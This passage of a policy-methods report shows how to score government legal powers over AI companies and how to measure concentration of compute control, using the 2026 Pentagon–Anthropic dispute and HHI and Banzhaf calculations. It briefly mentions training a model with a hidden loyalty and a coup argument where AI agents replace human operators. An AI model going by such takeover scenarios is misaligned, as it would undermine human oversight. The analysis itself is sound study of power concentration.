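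The demands add up to a reach score from 0 to 12, and the other five items add up to an ease-of-use score from 0 to 10. Coders also record the law's expiry date, the kinds of company it covers and a dated list of occasions when the government used it. The record of use does not count toward either score, so an analyst can later check whether scores based only on the law's text predicted how the government used it.

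Each law should have its own row. If a coder gave each country the highest score from any of its laws, a country with a broad wartime law and a narrow peacetime one would appear to have broad powers in peacetime.

### The Defense Production Act, clause by clause

The main US law for directing private companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950. News reports often treat it as a single power, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several. Suppose an American cloud company has 10,000 chips, all rented to commercial customers:

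- Priority orders: the government can require the company to fill a defense order first. If the order needs 2,000 chips, some other customers have to wait. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
- Compelled contracts: the government can require the company to accept an order that it would rather decline. It is unclear whether this covers products the company doesn't sell. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject such an order unless the department directs otherwise.
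- Allocation: the government can decide who gets how much of a material, service or facility, and on what conditions. It might reserve 6,000 of the chips for military work and leave 4,000 for everyone else. Presidents rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but have seldom used the power since.
- Information: the government can demand reports. The Biden administration used this part of the Act to make AI companies report on training and safety tests, under an order that has since been rescinded.

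The US Defense Production Act no longer allows seizure, because Congress let its provisions on requisitioning property expire in 1953. Refusing an order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its managers may take the prison term seriously.

The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, who can delegate them. According to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a September order let the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers independently of each other. The number of officials who can use the Act can therefore change without a vote in Congress.

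The Act also lets the government spend money to expand production. A coder should list this spending apart from orders that a company had to obey, because a subsidy compels nobody. Several recent uses of the Act are subsidies. In October 2026 the administration put funds from the Act into a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026) and into fuel refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the Act has become a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

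### Whether the Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it to December 11. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the president signed it on September 2, according to Smith (2026) in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. Smith lists several other programs that the law extended but not the Defense Production Act, so a coder who relied on the article would have missed the renewal.

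In early December the Act is therefore in force, but only for a few more days unless Congress extends it. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap, until February or March. Like the last stopgap, it could include an extension of the Act. The stopgap of November 2025 also included one, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). But government funding has already lapsed twice in 2026. If Congress misses this deadline too and doesn't renew the Act separately, all the powers listed above will lapse, and the Act's score for reach will fall to zero.

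### China, Britain and France

Several Chinese laws grant similar powers. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 has the widest reach of any law coded here. After the Standing Committee of the national legislature decides on mobilization, governments down to the county level can requisition civilian facilities and equipment, which would include data centers. The state can also take control of information networks. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can begin mobilization before the Standing Committee decides, while reporting to it. Under China's criminal law, refusing a military requisition in wartime is punishable by up to three years in prison.

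China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even without an emergency. It requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work and lets intelligence agencies use or requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings. The law doesn't mention servers or AI models, so most demands made under it score 1.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the only ones here that mention retraining. A company that finds its model producing illegal content must fix the problem, for example with further training. Regulators can also require the company to explain its training data, and they can suspend the service. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not models that a company uses internally.

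Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows emergency regulations that confiscate property, with or without compensation, or ban specified activities. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Britain has used its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 much more. With a judicial commissioner's approval, a minister can secretly require a telecommunications operator to provide services to the intelligence agencies or to keep the ability to remove its own encryption. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after reportedly receiving such an order. The Act defines an operator broadly enough to include many cloud providers, but it is less certain whether the definition covers a company that only develops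 models.

The French government can requisition any person, company, property or service to counter a present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities. Parliament rewrote this part of the defense code in 2023. A requisition normally requires a decree from the Council of Ministers, but the prime minister can act alone in urgent defense cases. Neither Parliament nor a court has to approve first, but the measures must be proportionate and end once they are unnecessary. Another article lets the state require companies that already have defense contracts to fill its orders first. France used a different law to requisition workers at a fuel depot during the October 2022 strikes, so that case does not belong in this row's record.

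A first coding of these seven laws gives the following scores for reach:

| Law | Information | Priority | New work | Model changes | Shutdown | Seizure | Reach (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| China, mobilization law | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| China, intelligence law | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| China, generative AI rules | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
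| Britain, Civil Contingencies Act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Britain, Investigatory Powers Act | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| France, requisition powers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The scores for ease of use put the same laws in a very different order:

| Law | Who | Trigger | Approval | Time limit | Penalty | Ease (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
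| China, mobilization law | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| China, intelligence law | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| China, generative AI rules | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Britain, Civil Contingencies Act | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Britain, Investigatory Powers Act | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| France, requisition powers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The American law ranks as the easiest to use, ahead of anything in China. This ranking reflects the legal texts fairly, but it is a poor guide to how freely companies can refuse. For example, China's mobilization law and Britain's Civil Contingencies Act both score 1 for approval, but the British Parliament can realistically reject a minister's regulations, while China's Standing Committee rarely opposes the party leadership. One remedy is to add a column for whether the government has lost a court case over the power in the past ten years.

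### Checking that two coders agree

Scores like these involve judgment, so two people should code every law without seeing each other's answers. They can then measure how much more often they agree than they would by chance.

The two tables contain 77 scores, not counting the totals: 10 zeros, 32 ones and 35 twos. Suppose a second coder gives 14 zeros, 28 ones and 35 twos, and matches the first on 62 of the 77, or 81%. Two coders who handed out the same numbers of zeros, ones and twos at random would also match on some of them:

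(10 × 14 + 32 × 28 + 35 × 35) ÷ 77² = 0.38

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this share:

(0.81 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 or more is reliable, and a value between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Weighted kappa suits this sheet better because it counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

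The coders should publish the kappa for the scores they gave before discussing their differences, then resolve each difference and tighten the definitions. Most disagreements will probably involve a score of 1. For example, one lawyer may think the Chinese intelligence agencies' right to requisition "sites" includes the servers inside, while another may think it covers only the building. At least one coder for each country should read the law in its original language.

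### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic offers a test of the American scores. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited using them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
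|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth threatens to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepts new terms by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3–6 | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk and orders its products removed within 180 days |
| Late March | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks one designation |
| April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other |
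| August 27 | Lin strikes down the first designation |
| September 3 | A Pentagon official says the label still applies |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the second designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The strength of the February threat depended on what the Pentagon wanted. In the first of two possibilities Rozenshtein considers, the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits. It could then argue that the weights would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein finds neither argument conclusive but thinks the law's broad wording on allocation somewhat favors the government.

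The Pentagon would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. A forced change might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat training decisions as a form of expression. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge refused one of those requests, though the FBI relied on a much vaguer law. The Act therefore scores 1 for model changes.

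In the end the Pentagon used procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, identifies the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as the basis for the surviving designation. The designation that Lin struck down rested on a different law, so the two courts could reach opposite results without either overruling the other.

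The Pentagon argued that a model with Anthropic's restrictions could fail in the middle of a military operation. The appeals court majority agreed that this was a serious danger and found the Pentagon's designation of the company reasonable, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

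Lin had accepted Anthropic's claim that the designation was punishment. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her observation that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic afterward, which she found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The February threat to invoke the Act is also hard to reconcile with the designation. Rozenshtein points out that the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while the designation treats it as a danger.

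A week after Lin's judgment, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk at the department and "for the Defense Industrial Base," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement did not necessarily defy the ruling, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. That designation affects contractors only where they put Claude into the department's information systems. Lin had blocked Hegseth's much broader order, which barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The dataset needs separate rows for the order and the designation, because a contractor that used Claude only for its own payroll was covered by the first but not the second.

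In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a related complaint that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

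### What the statute alone would have predicted

No order under the Defense Production Act has become public, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. An analyst who had only the Act's scores in February would probably have expected the Pentagon to issue an order and Anthropic to obey it, perhaps while challenging it in court, because the Act scores the maximum for ease and its penalties include prison for managers.

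The 2018 law that the Pentagon did use would have scored zero for reach, because it can't make a company do anything. It only lets the government stop buying from the company and keep its products out of government systems. Even so, Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The sheet therefore needs a seventh item alongside the demands, exclusion from government business, with a note of how much of the company's revenue depends on the government and its contractors.

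The prediction looks better if the question is whether companies in general give way. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too, all without being ordered to. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed to make the threat credible, not to win in court. If so, the score measures bargaining power fairly well but poorly predicts which law officials will use. However, one dispute can't establish this, and the companies may have agreed for commercial reasons.

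The case also shows why a column for government losses in court is useful. Anthropic won a judgment against the defense secretary and kept selling to the public during the dispute. A Chinese company that refused a similar demand would be unlikely to do either.

### Threats without orders

Informal pressure needs its own table, with columns for the threat, the law behind it, who confirms it and what the company did. In October 2026, US officials threatened to use export controls against AI labs that would not cooperate. After the June order against Anthropic, a lab might comply in response to a threat alone, leaving no new order for an analyst to find. The same problem affects the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409.

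Many threats to use a legal power are impossible to confirm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, and returned 11 days later. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), a Newsweek article, describes a Washington Post report that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter. A Pentagon official told Newsweek that the conversations "never happened."

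The president could not have used the Act to reinstate Huang directly, because its clause on priority orders excludes employment contracts. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* also notes that the president cannot use the Act to change a private company's personnel. But an administration official told the Post that the Act could be used to force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. A coder should mark the threat as disputed and leave it out of the Act's record of use. The evidence that the president influenced the decision does not depend on an anonymous source, because Trump said publicly that he had "convinced" the board.

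### Shares in companies

A government can also gain influence over a company by owning part of it. The size of the stake matters less than the rights that come with it:

| Score | The state's position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No shares | |
| 1 | Shares without a board seat or veto | United States in Intel, about 10% |
| 2 | A minority stake with a board seat or veto | China in a ByteDance subsidiary, 1% |
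| 3 | A majority of the votes | China in China Mobile |

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take its Intel stake and to vote with the company's board in most cases. China's 2021 stake in the ByteDance subsidiary is a tenth as large but lets a state investor appoint one of three directors. Stakes can also be indirect. The French state owns about a quarter of Thales, which is the majority owner of the cloud company S3NS.

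A passive stake can still matter if the government is also the company's customer and regulator, because managers may not want to offend a shareholder that can withhold an export license. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that in June a Senate panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, along with an oversight board and regular briefings. If these provisions become law, the briefings could give analysts a better list of the stakes than they can now assemble from press releases.

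## Calculating how concentrated control is inside one country

Legal powers and share stakes show who could influence AI companies, but not whether one person or many people decide how a country's compute is used. Standard formulas from economics and political science can measure how concentrated that control is, but the result depends heavily on whom the analyst counts as a separate holder.

### Four measures

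Each measure starts from a list of holders and the share of compute that each one has:

- Top share: the combined share of the largest few holders, such as the top two or five.
- Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI): the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs from near 0, for a very large number of tiny holders, to 10,000 for a single one. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of holders, which is how many equal-sized holders would produce the same HHI.
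- Smallest group: the fewest holders whose combined share passes a threshold, such as half.
- Banzhaf index: how often each holder makes the difference between a group that passes the threshold and one that fails. The analyst lists every group that passes, counts how many of them would fail if a given holder left, and divides that count by the total for all holders.

The HHI is best known from merger reviews. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The lawyer John Banzhaf published the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, in 1965 to show that some towns on a New York county board had votes that could never change an outcome.

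### The five largest US developers

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025, including compute they rented. The table shows the formulas' results for Epoch AI's median estimates, with a threshold of half for the Banzhaf index.

| Developer | Thousand H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share | Share squared | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% | 809 | 2/7 |
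| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% | 668 | 2/7 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% | 377 | 1/7 |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% | 264 | 1/7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% | 101 | 1/7 |
| Total | 6,127 | | | 2,219 | |

The HHI is about 2,220, so the effective number of developers is 10,000 ÷ 2,220, or 4.5. Five developers of equal size would give 5, so by this measure compute is spread fairly evenly among the five. The smallest group with more than half the compute has two members, OpenAI and DeepMind, which together have 54%.

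The Banzhaf index counts how often each developer is needed to give a group more than half of the compute. Five developers can form 31 groups, and 16 of those have a majority. OpenAI and DeepMind have a majority together. Without the other, each of them needs two of the remaining three developers. Those three have only 46% between them, so they can't reach a majority on their own. OpenAI and DeepMind are therefore each needed in 8 groups, and each of the others in 4. These counts add up to 28, so OpenAI's share is 8/28, or 2/7.

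Anthropic has almost twice as much compute as SpaceXAI but the same Banzhaf score, because whenever adding Anthropic would bring a group's share of total compute above half, adding SpaceXAI instead would too.

These results cover only the five developers on the list. Epoch AI began with the largest American ones, partly because it knows the American industry best, and it has no comparable figures for Chinese developers. The list also leaves out Microsoft's and Amazon's internal AI laboratories, which could be large. If one of these laboratories used as much compute as SpaceXAI, the HHI would fall to about 1,920 and the effective number would rise to 5.2.

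### What the threshold assumes

Companies do not vote with their chips, so a threshold of half is meaningful only if having more than half lets a group do something that it otherwise couldn't. Few uses of AI work that way. It is better to begin with a particular use and ask how much compute it needs:

| Threshold | Possible meaning | Smallest group | Banzhaf, largest to smallest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
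| 195,000 H100s | Repeat the Grok 4 training run in 100 days | 1 | 1/5 each |
| Half | Have more compute than all the others | 2 | 2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 |
| Two-thirds | Have twice as much as all the others | 3 | 3/11, 3/11, 2/11, 2/11, 1/11 |
| 95% | Pause development almost completely | 5 | 1/5 each |

The first and last rows have the same Banzhaf scores, but any one of the five could repeat the Grok 4 run alone, while a nearly complete pause would need all five to agree. An analyst who publishes Banzhaf scores should always give the size of the smallest group needed as well.

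### Carrying the uncertainty through

Epoch's intervals are wide, especially for DeepMind and Meta. An analyst can find the limits by looking for the most equal and the most unequal combinations of values inside them:

- Most equal: OpenAI at 1,251, SpaceXAI at 700 and the other three at about 1,050 each. The HHI is 2,060, the effective number is 4.9, and it takes three developers to pass half.
- Most unequal: DeepMind at 2,549 and the others at their lowest values. The HHI is 2,810, the effective number is 3.6, and it takes two to pass half.

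This is a worst-case range. A simulation that drew each developer's figure at random would probably give a narrower one, because all five figures are unlikely to be at extreme values at once. An error that changes all five by the same proportion, such as a wrong assumption about the power each chip needs, would not affect the results, because the shares would stay the same.

Which developers are most powerful is less certain than the overall level of concentration. If DeepMind is at the bottom of its interval, at 1,008, and the others stay at their medians, the HHI is still about 2,220. But Anthropic moves into second place, so its Banzhaf score doubles to 2/7 and DeepMind's falls to 1/7.

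The Anthropic figure also comes from a source with an interest in it, since Epoch AI based it mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest a much lower figure, about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch offers several possible explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic grew fastest late in the year and that its chips are cheaper. Using the lower figure would raise the HHI by only about 100 points.

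Compute is hard to assign when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers. Epoch thinks OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses this way, and counting them could add up to 25% to it. Anthropic's total includes such chips, which make up roughly 10% of it. A developer may be unable to move these chips to its own research, so an analyst who wants to measure control has good reason to exclude them. Including them for both developers gives an HHI of about 2,330, and excluding them for both gives about 2,230.

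A single contract can greatly change the Banzhaf scores. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 covers about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, with all other December 2025 holdings unchanged, would raise the HHI only to about 2,360. But any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would then hold more than half of the total, so no group would need Meta or SpaceXAI to reach a majority. Meta's score would fall from 1/7 to zero with no change in the number of chips it has. This result depends on a margin of fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

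### The same calculation by owner

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of the compute in the developer table but own almost none of it, so a table of owners has mostly different companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Epoch AI has also published a figure of "about two-thirds", which probably predates its correction for double-counting Oracle's chips. The five owned roughly 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which is 68% of a world total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected 20 million.

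Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for individual companies. Rounded, and with the same threshold of half, they produce these scores:

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Banzhaf | Banzhaf with Google at 4.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 35% | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 24% | 1/6 | 2/7 |
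| Amazon | 2.5 | 17% | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 16% | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 7% | 0 | 1/7 |

The HHI is about 2,430 and the effective number is 4.1, close to the results for developers. Google and any one of Microsoft, Amazon or Meta together hold more than half, but Oracle's share is too small to bring any group from below half to above it.

The last column uses 4.25 million for Google, the low end of Epoch's interval of 4.25 million to 5.85 million. Google then needs Microsoft or two of the smaller companies, and Oracle's score rises from zero to 1/7. The same would happen if Google's TPU chips were about 20% less useful than their peak speed suggests.

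These shares leave out the 29% of world compute that other owners hold. Measured against the full 20 million H100-equivalents, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than half. The HHI is harder to calculate because nobody knows how the remaining compute is divided. Epoch AI identifies about 0.85 million H100-equivalents at CoreWeave and 0.55 million at xAI, which leaves about 4.3 million. If very many small owners share that 4.3 million, the HHI is about 1,270 and the effective number is 7.9. If one owner holds all of it, the HHI is about 1,730 and the effective number is 5.8. The actual HHI must lie between these limits, probably closer to 1,270, because dozens of smaller cloud companies own many of these chips.

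Squaring the share of Epoch AI's "China" category would treat Alibaba, Tencent and hundreds of other organizations as one owner. This is appropriate only if the analyst has already concluded that the Chinese government controls them all.

The table also simplifies the ownership of some American sites. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, for example, but Epoch credits all of it to xAI. If those investors have a say in who may rent the chips, the table overstates xAI's control.

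### If one government can direct every firm

Suppose the US government could order all five developers to run whatever it wanted. The government would then be the only holder that mattered, even though the chips had stayed where they were and the companies had kept the same owners. The HHI would be 10,000, the effective number would be one, and the government would have the entire Banzhaf index.

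A more realistic law might let the government reserve part of each company's compute. If it can direct a fraction *g* of every developer's chips, it becomes a sixth holder:

HHI = *g*² × 10,000 + (1 − *g*)² × 2,220

| Fraction the government can direct | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1,820 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3,050 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 6,490 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

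When the government holds 20% of the compute, measured concentration falls, because the government takes compute from larger holders and the formula counts it as one more competitor. This would not reassure someone worried about state power, because the government also has police, courts and an army, and could use its compute alongside them in ways no company could. The HHI is therefore a poor measure of how much a new legal power increases the risk of abuse.

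An analyst has to take *g* from a scenario, such as a government order to reserve 60% of a cloud company's chips for military work. The reach scores in the coding sheet for laws don't give this value, because a score of 7 out of 12 doesn't mean that a government can direct 7/12 of the chips.

### Choosing the unit

The same country can therefore appear to have one effective holder, or four, or more than a dozen:

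| Who counts as a holder | Effective number |
|---|---|
| The five developers | 4.5 |
| The five largest owners | 4.1 |
| Everyone using compute in the United States | Up to 9–16 |
| A government that can direct every firm | 1 |

For the third row, the five developers' compute is divided by all the compute running in the United States, which is 72% of the world total. The world total is 12 million H100-equivalents if new chips take two quarters to start running, and 16 million if they take one. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that all other users are tiny, and it is rough because some of the five developers' chips are abroad.

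The right row depends on what someone wants to do with the compute. Training a model with a hidden loyalty requires the cooperation of people at a developer, so developers are the right unit. Stopping a customer's service takes only the people who run the cloud. In both cases, counting more distant companies makes control look more dispersed than it is.

A measure of control should also count the parties needed to start a project separately from those able to stop it. Anthropic can run a large training job on Amazon's chips only if both companies are willing, but either of them can end it. Requiring the consent of five independent parties lets any one of them prevent a harmful project, but it also lets any one of them shut down a useful service that everyone depends on.

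Concentration among developers may also rise quickly. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In a simple scenario, they start at 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. After five years they would have about 80%. If they split that evenly, their two shares alone would contribute 3,200 points to the global HHI.

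### Counting the people who have to agree

Dividing a company's compute among the people who make its decisions would understate how concentrated control is. Suppose a developer of OpenAI's size has a board of seven. Crediting each director with a seventh of its compute would lower the HHI for the five developers from 2,220 to about 1,530, even though no director alone could use any of it.

A better method keeps each organization whole and separately counts the people whose consent a particular use requires:

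1. Name the use. "Moving a fifth of the chips to a new project" and "selling the company" need different people to agree.
2. List everyone who has to approve it or carry it out, including the engineers whose permissions the job needs.
3. List everyone else who could block it, and check whether they would find out in time.
4. For each person, record who could replace them and how quickly. If a chief executive can dismiss a security chief and appoint a more cooperative one within a day, the security chief's refusal causes only a delay.
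5. Report two counts: how many people have to agree today, and how many still have to agree once the others have been replaced.

The evidence for companies includes share registers, articles of incorporation, descriptions of board committees and safety policies. Published documents rarely name the engineers who can start a large job or copy the weights, so the second step usually needs interviews or leaks.

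In a government, the chain of command determines control, as share votes do in a company. Suppose a president wants a national laboratory to run a secret surveillance model. The order might go through a cabinet secretary, an agency head, a laboratory director and four system operators, so eight people have to agree, including the president. The US president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will and name an acting successor, and similar powers apply to some officials further down the chain. If all three managers are replaceable, the second count is five, made up of the president and the four operators. The coup argument is partly a prediction that AI agents could do the operators' work, which would reduce the second count to one.

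### Meta's filings

Meta is a good company to work through because its public filings describe an unusually simple structure. In early 2025 it had about 2.2 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and about 340 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, controlled nearly all the Class B shares. His part of the votes was therefore about:

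(340 million × 10) ÷ (2.2 billion + 340 million × 10) = 61%

He owned only about 13% of the company. The four measures disagree about what this means:

- Top share: 61% of the votes.
- Effective number: 2.7, if all the other shareholders are small.
- Smallest group that passes half: one.
- Banzhaf index: 100% for Zuckerberg and nothing for anyone else.

The Banzhaf index is the best measure here because shareholders actually vote and the threshold is half the votes. One shareholder can outvote all the others combined, so the effective number of 2.7 is misleading in suggesting that control is shared.

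Zuckerberg's majority also lets him choose who sits on the board. Directors can withhold approval, and they have legal duties to the other shareholders, who can sue. But Zuckerberg can replace directors who resist, so only the first of the two counts includes their consent. Meta warns investors in its annual reports that he can determine the result of any shareholder vote.

Decisions about computing may not involve the board at all. Epoch estimates that Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and that its AI laboratory used about half of them. The rest mostly ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users. If Zuckerberg moved another fifth of the total to the laboratory, its compute would rise from 996,000 to about 1.34 million H100-equivalents, which would put Meta ahead of Anthropic in the developer table. Formally, only he would have to consent,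 but the engineers who reassign the chips would also have to cooperate.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a more complicated structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had about 52% of the votes in early 2025, split roughly evenly, so neither could win a vote alone. If all other shareholders voted as one bloc, any two of the three voters would have a majority, and each would have a Banzhaf score of 1/3, even though the bloc had 48% of the votes. In practice, thousands of shareholders rarely vote alike, so that score understates Page's and Brin's power. But neither is Alphabet's chief executive, so many daily decisions about chips don't need their consent.

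OpenAI's history shows that formal rights can differ greatly from actual power. In November 2023, four of its six directors used their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's chips but had no vote on the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. An analyst who had looked only at the company's rules would have concluded that four people were enough to remove him.

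Anthropic has another kind of check, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Whether this makes misuse harder depends on what the trustees can learn and how fast they can act. If an abuse would take a week and replacing directors would take a month, the trustees shouldn't be counted among the people who would have to agree to it.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

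Some researchers want to combine different sources of power, such as chips, votes and laws, in one measure. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose an index of how AI shifts power among technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. They have published a framework but no scores.

The framework treats power as a relationship between two parties instead of something that one party simply has. For each pair, it records six things. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 could fill them in like this:

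| Dimension | Meaning | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | What the first party can draw on | Export control law |
| Means | How it uses that | An order from the Commerce Department |
| Scope | Which actions of the other party it can affect | Whom Anthropic serves |
| Degree | How much it changes the chance of those actions | Close to certain |
| Cost to the first party | What using the power costs | American users lost the models too |
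| Cost to the second party | What complying costs | 19 days without its best products |

This framework is much more informative than a share of chips. Recording the harm to the first party is especially useful, because a government that harms itself by using a power will probably use it less often. The framework also records power in both directions, so Anthropic's influence over the government would have its own row.

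Using only four groups is a serious weakness when measuring concentration inside a country. The entire technology sector is one entry, so a merger of OpenAI and Google would not change the list of holders. Kim and colleagues recognize that companies differ and suggest that a finished index could divide the sector into about ten parts, but that would take a lot of work. Four groups have 12 relationships, counting each direction separately, and 72 entries across the six dimensions. Replacing the technology sector with ten companies would make 13 parties, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

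Kim and colleagues want experts to settle the details through the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the results are stable. Anonymity helps because an expert from a small charity might otherwise defer to one from a large AI company. However, the answers can stabilize without being correct, because few outside experts know who can start a large job at OpenAI, and they will not find out through several rounds of discussion.

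### The problem of weights

Any index that combines different things needs weights, and these can decide the ranking. Suppose Norland and Ostria each have two scores from 0 to 100, where a higher number means that control is more concentrated:

| | Concentration of compute | Government's legal power | Average | Average with 60% on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 80 | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Ostria | 40 | 75 | 57.5 | 54 |

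Ostria is slightly more concentrated than Norland when the weights are equal, but Norland is more concentrated when compute's weight is above about 53%. No evidence could show that 55% is the right weight and 50% is wrong.

Averaging also lets a low score offset a high one. If Norland's government had full legal power over every company, it could direct all the country's compute no matter how many firms owned it, so a low score for concentration among the firms should not reduce the total. Taking the higher of the two scores avoids this, but treats a country with one serious danger the same as a country with two.

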